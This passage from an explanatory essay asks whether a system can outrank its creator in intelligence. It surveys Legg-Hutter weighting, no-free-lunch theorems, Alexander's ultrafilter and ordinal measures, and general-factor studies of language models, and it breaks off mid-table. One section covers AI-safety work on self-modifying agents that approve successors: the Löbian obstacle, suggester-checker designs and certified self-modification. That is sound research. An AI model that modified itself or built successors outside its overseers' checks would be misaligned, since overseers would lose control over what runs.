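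Leike and Hutter proved similar results for AIXI. AIXI's score on the ordinary measure can be arbitrarily close to the minimum if its builder uses a suitably rigged machine to set its initial assumptions. They also proved that any computable policy, including doing nothing, can get almost the highest score if the measure is based on a suitable machine. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

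These machines are absurd, and Leike and Hutter say researchers should regard them as unnatural. But excluding them requires a definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines simulate one another. It failed because the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose that machine.

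The definition as it stands is "entirely subjective", but the measure is not useless. *Universal Intelligence* reports that natural choices of machine made little difference to the ranking of the simple agents it considered, which ranged from agents that act at random to ones capable of basic learning and planning. We have no similar assurance for a person and a language model, each of which is much better than the other at some things. Their ranking could easily depend on details of the machine's language that nobody would consider a view about intelligence.

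The weights can also be understood as the probabilities that an agent will face each environment. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), whatever weights an evaluator uses, the agent with the highest score is the one that would do best on average if its environment were drawn at random with those probabilities. Evaluators who choose different machines are therefore making different assumptions about which environments an agent is likely to face. They can disagree about whether the creator or the system would do better, and each can be right under their own assumptions.

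### The no-free-lunch theorems

If an evaluator drops the preference for simple environments and treats a finite number of possibilities equally, which might seem fairer, the result is always a tie. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known theorems of this kind in the 1990s. Wolpert's own results concern learning from examples. He and Macready together showed that any two methods of searching for the best option perform equally well on average over all possible problems, provided that neither tries the same option twice.

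For example, suppose someone sees the first two symbols of a sequence of three, each 0 or 1, and must predict the third. There are eight possible sequences. A creator always predicts that the second symbol will repeat, and she is right for 000, 100, 011 and 111. Her system always predicts that the symbol will change, and it is right for the other four. Any other rule would also be right for exactly four, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another. If all eight sequences count equally, the creator, her system and a tossed coin do equally well on average.

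Now suppose that 000 and 111 have a weight of 0.3 each and the other six sequences share the remaining 0.4 equally. The two rules tied under equal weights, but now the creator's is right with probability 0.6 + 0.133, or about 73 per cent, and the system's with about 27 per cent.

These theorems prove that no method is better than another on average when every logically possible problem counts the same. They don't prove that general intelligence is impossible, though people sometimes cite them as proof of that. Most logically possible problems have no pattern, so past experience is no guide to what comes next. In a world with regularities, a system can be better than its creator at finding and using them across a very wide range of situations.

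The Legg-Hutter measure avoids the tie because its weights are unequal. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. Saying yes wins the note, so a sensible player soon says yes every time. In one version, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no then and survive. With equal weights, traps like this would cancel out the advantage of learning. But the game with the trap usually gets less weight, because its program is longer when it needs extra instructions for the exception.

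The theorems imply that a system can have more general ability than its creator only if some environments are treated as more likely or more important than others. Anyone who claims that a system has more general ability therefore needs to explain which environments they give more weight.

Leike and Hutter proved a related result that involves no averaging: over all computable environments, no agent dominates another. An agent that dominated another, by doing at least as well in every environment and better in some, would rank higher on any reference machine. But if a creator and her system would act differently at some point, there is an environment that leads both of them to that point, then gives the full reward to an agent that acts as the creator does and nothing to any other. The creator scores higher there even if the system is better almost everywhere else. If the evaluator leaves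 out such contrived environments, as ordinary tests do, one agent can dominate another.

### Letting the environments vote

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proposed comparing two agents without giving either a score. He treated each environment as a voter, which votes for the system if the system earns more reward there than its creator does. The size of the lead doesn't matter, just as a chess player gets no extra credit for winning by a large margin.

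Alexander defends this by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times larger. The units of reward are arbitrary, so he sees no reason for them to affect the ranking. In the example of three tasks, marking the board game out of 200 changed the result, but it would not change any votes.

But a simple majority vote has a well-known fault. Suppose there are three environments, and a creator has made a system that has made a successor.

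| | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | Creator | System | Successor |
| Second environment | System | Successor | Creator |
| Third environment | Successor | Creator | System |

The creator does better than the system in two of the three environments, the system does better than the successor in two, and the successor does better than the creator in two, so this comparison doesn't show which of them is the most intelligent.

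Alexander avoids such circles with an ultrafilter, a device from mathematical logic that specifies which groups of environments can decide the vote. For any group, either it or the group of all remaining environments must be decisive. A decisive group must stay decisive when environments are added to it, and the environments that two decisive groups share must also form a decisive group. Majority voting fails the last condition. The first and third environments decide the vote for the creator over the system, and the first and second decide it for the system over the successor, but the first environment, the only one in both groups, cannot decide a vote alone.

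The last condition makes the ranking consistent. Suppose the creator does better than the system in one winning group of environments, and the system does better than the successor in another. Then the creator does better than the successor in every environment that belongs to both groups. Those shared environments also form a winning group, so the creator outranks the successor.

With a finite number of environments, the only rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one environment decides every comparison. That would be a poor test of intelligence, because Alexander proved that for any agent and any single environment, another agent can earn the same reward by repeating the first agent's moves from memory and ignoring everything it observes. The harness that replayed recorded human games on ARC-AGI-3 worked in much the same way.

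With infinitely many environments, rules without a dictator do exist, but logicians have proved that nobody can write one out explicitly. The choice of rule doesn't matter if the system beats its creator in all but a finite number of environments, because every rule without a dictator then ranks the system higher. But if each of them wins in infinitely many, some rules rank the creator higher and others the system. On a list of all computable environments, any two agents that ever act differently will each win in infinitely many, because there are endless variations of the contrived environments that favour one or the other. Voting therefore makes the comparison independent of units, but the result still depends on someone's choice of rule. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different sets of voters might measure different kinds of intelligence.

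Once the rule is fixed, any two agents are comparable, the ranking has no cycles, and adding a third agent never changes the order of the first two. Alexander also proved that if each member of one team outranks the corresponding member of another, the first team outranks the second. His simplest team has two members, and the first observation determines which one takes control.

This can fail when margins count, even though it may sound obvious. Suppose Ann is in charge of one team's morning tasks and Bob of its afternoon tasks, and Cora and Dan divide another team's work in the same way.

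| | Morning | Afternoon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Cora | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bob | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Dan | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Ann has a higher total than Cora, and Bob has a higher total than Dan. But Ann and Bob together score only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, while Cora and Dan score 1.0, because each works at the right time of day.

Voting also has the odd consequence, proved by Alexander, that a team of this kind always ranks exactly level with one of its members. Either the environments in which the first member takes charge form a winning group, or those left to the second member do. Within the winning group, the team acts exactly like the member in charge. A creator and a colleague with different strengths would therefore rank no higher as a team than the better of the two alone. Yet in the earlier example, the designer and her colleague beat the system at everything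 by sharing out the tasks. Alexander says that he considers only narrow forms of teamwork, and this result is a good reason to think that his rankings miss part of what makes groups capable.

He also warns against applying his method to humans, because his agents are rules that do not change from one environment to the next. The method is better suited to comparing a program with another that it wrote.

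### People against a simple learning algorithm

Researchers have tried to turn these ideas into a test that both people and machines can take. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues recruited 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers, aged 20 to 50, from a university department. They compared these participants with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and corrects it as rewards arrive.

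Each participant completed seven exercises, and the algorithm completed the same ones. Each exercise took place in three to nine cells with randomly generated connections. Two characters called Good and Evil moved through the cells in a repeating pattern, leaving rewards and penalties where they went. The player could see everything but did not know which character was which, and had to work out the pattern to follow Good and avoid Evil. Exercises lasted 20 to 80 steps. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a player who moved at random could expect an average of 0.

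People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, since a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given them an unfair hint. The average rewards were close:

| | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |

The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 20 people, the results are compatible with a modest lead for either side. The researchers measured a pattern's complexity by how well a computer could compress it. Both people and the algorithm did worse on more complex patterns, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for the algorithm.

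Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they inferred that the test was probably not general enough, not that Q-learning was as intelligent as university staff. They trusted their own ranking of the two more than the test. This seems reasonable when the machine is so simple, but anyone could use the same argument to dismiss any test that a machine wins, so it needs support from specific faults in the test.

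Some of the faults they found concern fairness. The researchers had chosen Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, while the people arrived without practice. But people could remember earlier exercises, whereas the algorithm started afresh each time. Longer exercises would not necessarily have helped the people, because they found some of the most complex patterns very difficult and Q-learning improves with more steps.

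The exercises were also flawed in what they left out. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, so the player had nobody to cooperate with or outwit. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) adds that the environments were small enough for Q-learning to store much of what mattered in its table. The exercises were also independent, so people could not use what they had learned in one to solve the next, although they are probably much better than a simple algorithm at building on earlier knowledge.

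Insa-Cabrera and colleagues came to doubt Legg and Hutter's weighting of environments. If an evaluator uses it to pick environments at random, very simple ones come up repeatedly, and an environment with a complexity of 1 bit would appear half the time. They questioned whether an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at all levels. They thought a better test would make environments with social interaction and accumulated knowledge more likely.

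That would probably improve the test but give up much of what made the formula attractive. Legg and Hutter wanted weights that came from the theory of computation, not from anyone's opinion about which abilities matter. ARC-AGI-3's designers chose the games themselves and decided how much each level counts. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the typical successful player in action efficiency is therefore a lead in those games, and a test that included negotiation or long apprenticeships might have had a different winner.

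## What follows if intelligence is what a system can know to be true?

Measures based on reward require someone to choose which environments count. Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, avoided that choice by removing the environment. He imagined an agent in an empty room, with no rewards, listing what it knows forever, and he ranked such agents by the mathematics on their lists. By this measure, a creator always ranks above her creation if she knows its code and knows that everything it knows is true.

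### Programs that print programs

Alexander needed mathematical facts that get harder without limit, and he found them in some very simple programs. The first is "End", which stops at once and prints nothing. The second prints the text "End" and stops. The third prints the text of the second, and so on.

He gave each program the smallest number greater than the numbers of all the programs it prints. "End" prints nothing, so its number is 0. The program that prints "End" gets 1, and the program that prints that program gets 2.

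A short program with a loop can print "End", wrap that text in a print command, print the result, and keep wrapping and printing forever. Its outputs have the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its own number has to be greater than all of them. No whole number is large enough, so mathematicians continue the count with ω (omega), the first number after all the finite ones, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more. Such numbers, called ordinals, mark positions in an order. If a queue contains one customer for every whole number, a latecomer who has to wait for all of them is at position ω, and the next person to arrive is at ω + 1.

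| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| "End" | Nothing | 0 |
| Print "End" | The program for 0 | 1 |
| Print the program for 1 | The program for 1 | 2 |
| The loop | The programs for 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω |
| Print the loop | The program for ω | ω + 1 |

A loop that starts from the ω program instead of "End" prints the programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, so its ordinal is ω·2. A program that prints an infinite series of such loops reaches ω². However far someone gets, there are larger ordinals they can't reach by repeating the last method.

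Counting down, however, always ends. The first step down from ω must land on a finite number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain. Counting down from any other ordinal also ends, so no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

A program's ordinal must be greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints, so a program that prints its own text has no ordinal. Alexander calls a program an ordinal notation if running it, then running any one of its outputs, and continuing in the same way must eventually lead to a program that prints nothing. No program can print all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a notation, so it would have to print its own text, and then it could not have an ordinal.

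### An agent's level

Alexander's knowing agents are idealised reasoners that know only true statements and know everything that follows logically from them. He considers only mechanical agents, whose knowledge a program could list. An agent's level of intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinal of every notation it knows to be an ordinal notation.

Anyone could type the loop program by accident, but recognising it as a notation takes an argument that covers all its outputs, because nobody can check infinitely many of them one by one. An agent that recognised every finite notation but lacked this argument would be at level ω. If it also recognised the loop, and could work out what simple programs print, it would recognise the program that prints the loop, the program that prints that one, and so on. Its level would then be at least ω·2.

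Alexander thinks that recognising ever larger ordinals takes pattern recognition, creativity and the ability to generalise. An agent can repeat any trick it already has, but it needs a new idea to go beyond the ordinals that repetition reaches. He also likes that no mechanical agent can reach the top of the scale, so there is always room for a higher score, unlike on a test with a maximum score.

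With ordinals, a creator can also stay ahead of creations that keep improving. If each creation scores at least one point more than the last on an ordinary scale, the series eventually passes any fixed score. But a creator at level ω stays above creations at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, however long the series continues.

An obvious objection is that few people would call this intelligence. Alexander admits that some very intelligent people have never heard of ordinals, and that intelligence may have many dimensions. In a later paper he suggests "mathematical-knowledge-level" as a possible name, which seems more accurate. His theorem is worth studying under either name, because part of it holds even if one rejects the measure.

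### Why the creator ranks higher

If a creator knows her system's code and knows that everything the system knows is true, a six-step proof shows that she ranks above it.

1. If someone told the system to spend eternity listing every notation it recognises, it would produce some list, possibly an infinite one.
2. The creator knows the code, so she can write a program that prints exactly this list. The program consists of the system's code and a routine that gives it the instruction. She does not have to run it.
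3. She knows that the system's knowledge is true, so she knows that everything on the list is a notation.
4. A program that prints nothing but notations is a notation, so she knows that her program is one.
5. Her program's ordinal is the smallest one greater than every ordinal on the list, which is the definition of the system's level.
6. Her own level is greater than the ordinal of any notation she recognises, so it is greater than the system's level.

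If the system recognises exactly the finite notations, its level is ω. The creator's program prints all of them, so the program's ordinal is also ω. The creator recognises that program, so her level is at least ω + 1.

If the system had its own code, it could write the same program about itself. If it also knew that all its knowledge was true, the six steps would put it above itself, which is impossible. So no mechanical knowing agent can know both its own code and its own truthfulness. The logician William Reinhardt proved this in 1985. Of the two, the code is easier to know. *Machine Self-Reference* gives the example of a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror and copies its complete program onto a board. An ideal agent can therefore print an exact copy of itself, but if it knows its own code, it cannot know that the copy is truthful.

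The theorem compares what two agents know at the same moment, so it does not limit what a creator can make. A creator could make a system that ranks above her and later learn from a reliable source that the system is truthful. She could then go through the six steps and name an ordinal as high as the system's level, overtaking the system without changing it. Knowing that a powerful reasoner never errs is itself a large piece of mathematical knowledge, and the theorem measures how much it adds to her level.

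### Chains of creators

If each creator in a series works alone, knows its creation's code and knows that the creation is truthful, the levels fall at every step. A decreasing series of ordinals must end, so the series of creations must end too. This conclusion does not depend on accepting the measure, since it says only that such a series is finite. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compares it to a principle Charles Darwin defended, that no line of organisms can continue forever with a single parent in every generation.

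The theorem doesn't fix the number of generations. A creator at level ω + 1 might make a system at level ω. That system might make one at level one million, and up to a million more generations could follow.

Alexander takes this as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, though he does not claim to have ruled it out. He considers several ways a creation might escape the theorem. Choosing parts of the design at random does not help. If the creator knows only that her system is one of ten possible systems, and still knows that it is truthful, she must know that all ten are truthful, so all ten rank below her.

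A system might also learn things after its creation that its creator does not know. Alexander replies that the system can have made only finitely many observations at any time, and that someone could tell the creator what they were. This restores her lead only if she can still vouch for the system afterwards. In one of his examples, an agent accepts that a certain program is a notation because it trusts a mathematics professor, so its creator would have to know that the professor was right. If nobody tells the creator about the observations, she may fall behind the system, as Samuel fell behind his checkers program.

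Alexander accepts one exception, in which two creators collaborate, each writing part of a system and keeping that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the result, but neither has the complete code, so neither can write the program in the second step. The system may then rank above both of them. But if a single earlier creator made both collaborators and could work out the finished system's code and truthfulness from theirs, the system must rank below that earlier creator.

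Alexander speculates that people who fear losing control of AI might limit its variety. If humanity made only one such system, it would have nobody to collaborate with, and the theorem would restrict its descendants, but only if the system refused to make successors it could not vouch for.

### The same pair ranked both ways

A creation that ranks lower can still be more useful. Alexander writes that it may run much faster than its creator, perform better in real time, and appear better at solving problems. Suppose a creator's level is ω·2 and her system's is ω, but in one hour the system solves 90 of 100 engineering problems and she solves 30. She is more intelligent by the ordinal measure, but the system is more intelligent by the reward it would earn on those problems. Both results are correct because the ordinal measure has no time limit and tests a kind of mathematics that the engineering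 problems may never need.

Alexander adds that without outside help the knowledge of such descendants "must degenerate". This is true of their ordinals, but they need not get worse at practical work. Every system in the chain could be better at engineering than the one that made it.

### Testing the assumptions

Real people and programs do not know everything that follows from what they know. If their deduction were perfect, anyone who knew the rules of chess would also know the best move in every position, because the rules determine it. A designer and her chess program would then know the same things about the game, and there would be no difference in skill between them, though such a difference is what made Samuel's result interesting.

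However, the proof uses very little deduction. A logician who knew that a particular system was truthful could work through the six steps in an afternoon. So the assumption of perfect deduction matters less to the argument than to the definition of a level.

That definition depends heavily on truthfulness. Everything follows from a contradiction, so an ideal reasoner that believed one would also believe that every program is a notation, and no ordinal would describe its intelligence. In his 2019 paper, Alexander imagines ordering real agents to list the relevant facts and then cutting off their senses. Some might say that 1 = 0 out of spite, or angrily demand their senses back, and he concedes that little can be said about such agents.

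Knowing the code is a modest requirement for a person or company that has the whole program. They only need to know what the program would be asked to do, and do not have to understand the code.

The weak point is the assumption that the creator knows her creation to be truthful. Alexander argues that a creator who wants a highly intelligent system should design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods, but she can try to do this without knowing whether she has succeeded. He cites a remark by the logician Kurt Gödel that a creator must know all the properties of his creatures, because they have only the ones he gave them. This resembles the old argument that a maker cannot pass on what she lacks. Turing's reply to Lovelace, that people do not immediately see everything that follows from what they know, is an objection to Gödel's remark too.

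### Arithmetic and its own consistency

An example from logic shows how a machine can make something stronger than itself whose correctness it cannot prove. Machine A lists everything that follows from the standard axioms of arithmetic. In 1931 Gödel proved that if these axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction, their consistency does not follow from them. The statement "arithmetic is consistent" is therefore missing from A's list, although nearly all mathematicians believe it.

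Machine A can easily print the code for machine B, which has the same axioms plus the statement that arithmetic is consistent. B lists everything that A lists and at least one more truth. But A cannot prove that B is truthful. Such a proof would show that B's axioms are consistent, and because they include all of A's axioms, A would have proved its own consistency.

A could just as easily print machine C, which adds the statement that arithmetic is *in*consistent. If arithmetic is consistent, C's axioms never lead to a contradiction either, even though the added one is false. C also lists more theorems than A does, so counting theorems would rank both B and C above their creator. A cannot prove which of their added statements is true.

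B's advantage over A is real, but it does not raise B's ordinal. Suppose the axioms of both machines also cover programs and notations, and B's extra axiom is now that all of A's axioms are consistent. Suppose also that B uses this axiom to prove that some program is a notation. A can rewrite the program so that it, and every program it prints, checks one more possible proof from A's axioms for a contradiction before each printing and stops for good if it finds one. If there is no contradiction, the rewritten program behaves like the original and B's argument applies. If there is one, all the printing stops early, and the finite collection that remains must be a notation. Either way the rewritten program is a notation, and A can prove this. Since there is in fact no contradiction, the rewritten program has the same ordinal as the original.

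A mechanical creator needs a different extra axiom to make something with a higher ordinal. Its own level is always the ordinal of some program that is a notation, but that it does not recognise as one. If it prints a copy of itself with the added axiom that this program is a notation, the copy ranks above it. The creator could be sure of printing such a copy by going through all possible programs and printing one copy for each. Most of the copies would be useless because their extra axiom would be false, and the creator could not pick out all the good ones, the same trouble Ashby's doodling child had with equations. The lone creator knows the code of every copy, so the only assumption of the theorem that fails here is that the creator knows its creation is truthful, and the theorem does not hold without that assumption.

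In 1964, the logician John Myhill described an endless series of machines in which each can prove more than its parent. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, whose offspring can do more than it can, shows how this can work. Each machine could carry a list of axioms and an instruction to build another machine with the same instruction, the same axioms, and one more axiom stating that the parent's axioms are consistent. If the axioms of arithmetic are true, every machine in the series proves only true statements and proves more than the one before.

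This endless series is compatible with Alexander's theorem because no machine in it can show that everything the next one proves is true. It is also consistent with the limit on complexity, because a description of the thousandth machine needs little more than the rule for adding axioms and the number 1,000. A mathematician who knows that arithmetic is true can show that every machine in the series proves only truths, so she knows something about each machine that it cannot prove about itself.

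### Machines that must trust their successors

A machine may build successors without being able to know whether they can be trusted, but researchers who want AI to be safe would like it to check first. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called their agents "tiling" because each one approves the construction of another very similar one, and the pattern repeats.

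Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a simple design for such a machine. One part, the suggester, is clever but not fully trusted. It proposes an action with a proof that the action should do at least as well as a safe default, such as doing nothing. Another part checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the machine takes the action, and otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes the machine's axioms can see that it should never do worse than the default.

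Now suppose the suggester proposes replacing the machine with a version that has a better suggester but the same axioms and checker. The machine has to prove that the new version's actions will be good. It cannot predict those actions, but it knows that the new version will act only on proofs. So it needs the principle that whatever these axioms prove is true.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. Write *T* for the axioms and Prov(*φ*) for "*T* proves *φ*". Löb proved that

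if *T* proves that Prov(*φ*) implies *φ*, then *T* already proves *φ*.

A machine that trusted its own axioms in general would prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if those axioms prove it. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A machine with consistent axioms therefore cannot rely on this general trust to approve even an obviously safe successor. This is the Löbian obstacle. The same limit stops Alexander's agents from vouching for their own copies, but here it applies to a machine that has to act.

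Removing the obstacle by letting the machine trust its successors leads to a different failure. Fallenstein and Soares describe a machine whose only goal is that someone presses a button at some time. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is fine, so the button will get pressed either way, and it waits. Each later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. In this case, a machine that cannot trust its successor does better, because it presses the button itself.

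One partial solution gives the machine a stack of theories. *T*<sub>0</sub> is a standard set of axioms for mathematics, *T*<sub>1</sub> adds the principle that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true, *T*<sub>2</sub> adds the same for *T*<sub>1</sub>, and so on. A machine that uses *T*<sub>7</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>6</sub>, which can approve one that uses *T*<sub>5</sub>, and so on. This sequence is a short version of Alexander's falling chain, because after seven rewrites the machine reaches *T*<sub>0</sub> and has to stop.

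Fallenstein and Soares also report a more promising result, an endless series of true theories, numbered upward instead of downward, in which each theory proves that the next one's proofs of certain statements can be trusted. These are statements such as "the machine does not destroy the world by time *t*", for every *t*, where a computer can check each time separately and a single failure would refute the whole statement.

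This is consistent with Alexander's theorem. The claim that a program is an ordinal notation is not of this simple kind, so a creator in the endless series cannot rely on its creation's claims about notations, and the third step of his proof fails here. Alexander's 2020 paper notes that such chains exist only for weaker languages. The restricted kind of trust may well be enough for someone worried about safety. She doesn't need to trust her system's claims about ordinals if she can trust its proofs that it will never do certain things.

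Other proposals change what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. It also credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with two ways to construct an endless series of agents. Each agent can justify activating the next, and their power to prove things never falls below a level fixed at the start.

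Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves, because Löb's theorem applies to those logics. It proposes two replacements that avoid the problem. The problem therefore affects more than machines that act on formal proofs, since researchers in game theory and computer science often start from those standard logics.

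In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with probability. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their first result concerns an agent that chooses its whole plan in advance. If only its outward behaviour affects its success, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any plan that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. But the agent settles everything at the start, so it never has to trust a later version whose choices it cannot foresee. Their second result, for an agent that decides one step at a time, assumes that the agent's separate decisions fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

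Using probabilities does not guarantee escape from the paradox of the button either. Fallenstein and Soares note that an earlier system built on probabilities ran into it in almost the same form. None of these results reaches the still harder goal set in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a successor that is more intelligent than its maker and remains trustworthy and helpful. Demski and colleagues say that such theorems have a long way to go before they can offer much practical advice. Earlier, a commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* granted that it was neither obvious nor certain that this work brings anyone closer to building safe AI, but defended it as a precise place to start.

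### Trained neural networks

Alexander's theorem doesn't apply well to a language model, which sometimes gives false answers, can contradict itself, and misses consequences of what it has just stated. Strictly speaking, the model has no ordinal level. An idealised version could list only what the model would say about notations after long reflection, but somebody would have to decide what reflection includes.

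The company that trained the model does have its complete code, including the billions of numbers that training produced. It could write a program that asks the model for notations forever and prints the answers. But nobody at the company knows that all the answers would be right, so the proof fails at the third step. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think a trained network must know less mathematics than its engineers.

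The system's engineers can still learn from it without vouching for it. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, the checker accepts a proof because every step is valid, however clever or unreliable the suggester is. A simple program can check an argument that the program's author would never have found. If a network supplies a correct proof that some program is a notation, a mathematician who checks the proof comes to know that notation too. She may need the network for every new proof, but she doesn't need to believe any of its outputs without one.

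Most of what people want from AI systems doesn't come with a proof, and the best substitute is usually statistical evidence. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that changes itself around a fixed trained model. It can alter only a small added component and its harness, and each change needs a certificate based on test results, with a fixed limit on the total risk of error. Such evidence can support trust in a successor without meeting the Löbian obstacle, because it doesn't involve asserting that the successor is always right. However, the certificates can only select among behaviours that the fixed model already produces, so the safety comes with a limit on how far the system can surpass its starting point.

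## Can a single score of general ability rank a person and a machine?

Psychologists have ranked people by a single score for more than a century, without first deciding which environments matter or what anyone can prove. They can do this because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, so one number carries much of the information in many scores. If this pattern also held for people and machines taken together, a single score might rank a system against its creator.

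### The g factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on varied mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that one quantity, general intelligence or *g*, contributed to performance on all the tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means there is no such tendency. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

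To extract a general factor, researchers first convert the tests to a common scale, with the same average and spread. One method then finds the first principal component, the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Factor analysis, a closely related method, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one, including chance errors. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. The average of the squared loadings is the factor's share of the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ. In human samples, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

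These percentages need careful reading. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first principal component accounts for a share of

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains about 52 per cent of the variance in a set of 20 tests and 60 per cent in a set of five. Five completely unrelated tests would still give 20 per cent, so using a short set of tests makes a general factor look stronger.

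*g* describes differences between people, not an amount of something inside each person. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no correlations and no *g*, but nobody would be less able. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the correlations from the claim that a single mental capacity causes them. Some psychologists accept the correlations but think they arise because the tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, or because abilities strengthen one another as a child develops.

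A machine may not share whatever causes people who do well on one test to tend to do well on others. For example, people who can repeat long strings of digits tend to do better on other tests too. In a 2022 exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out that a few lines of code can recall digits far better than any human. That is no reason to expect the code to pass a history exam. Memory for digits helps predict other abilities in people because of how people differ from one another, and the program is not part of that population.

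### A common factor among language models

Ilić and Gignac examined whether language models have a general factor of their own by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. After removing near-copies from the 3,862 models on a public leaderboard in March 2024, they compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, history, law and common sense. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance in scores. Models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, tended to score higher on the general factor.

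The factor is stronger than the human one, but the comparison is not quite fair. All 12 tests used text, and none covered spatial ability. Many were also far longer than a human test, which reduces chance error and so raises correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Ilić and Gignac had also dropped some questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of the same test, which may have strengthened the factor slightly. They had expected four narrower abilities below the general one, but that analysis failed, and they reached their final model only after exploring the data.

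Later studies have found much the same thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same percentage for a first principal component across eight tests in Danish. An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023), found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. But according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so those results are compatible with a general factor above the three.

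In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. This is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. After he removed a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the average correlation was 0.71. The formula above then gives (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5, or about 77 per cent, which is the figure he reports. Five human tests with an average correlation of 0.5 would give 60 per cent, so the factor is still stronger in the models, but the gap is smaller than a comparison of 90 per cent with 40 or 50 per cent would suggest.

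| | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, without the time trend | 19 | 5 | 77% |

Krakauer also argues that the general factor has begun to break up as companies build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024. The later group contains only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a change. The share may also have fallen because the best models all score near the top of the tests, which leaves little difference between them and lowers the correlations.

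His evidence for specialisation hidden beneath the general factor is also weaker than it looks. When he subtracted that factor, most of the correlations between what remained were negative, with an average of −0.24. But his factor weights the five tests almost equally, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average. The remainders then add up to roughly zero, and if they vary by similar amounts, their correlations must average about −1/4 whatever the models are like. More interestingly, two pairs of tests stayed clearly positively correlated: hard mathematics with hard science, and school arithmetic with programming.

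### Two groups on the same tests

There is good evidence for a common factor among language models, at least on written tests. There is also a common factor among people. But people and models need not differ along the same line, as an invented example shows. Three people and three models take a vocabulary test and a maze test.

| | Vocabulary | Maze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 40 | 60 | 100 |
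| Person B | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Person C | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Model B | 90 | 30 | 120 |
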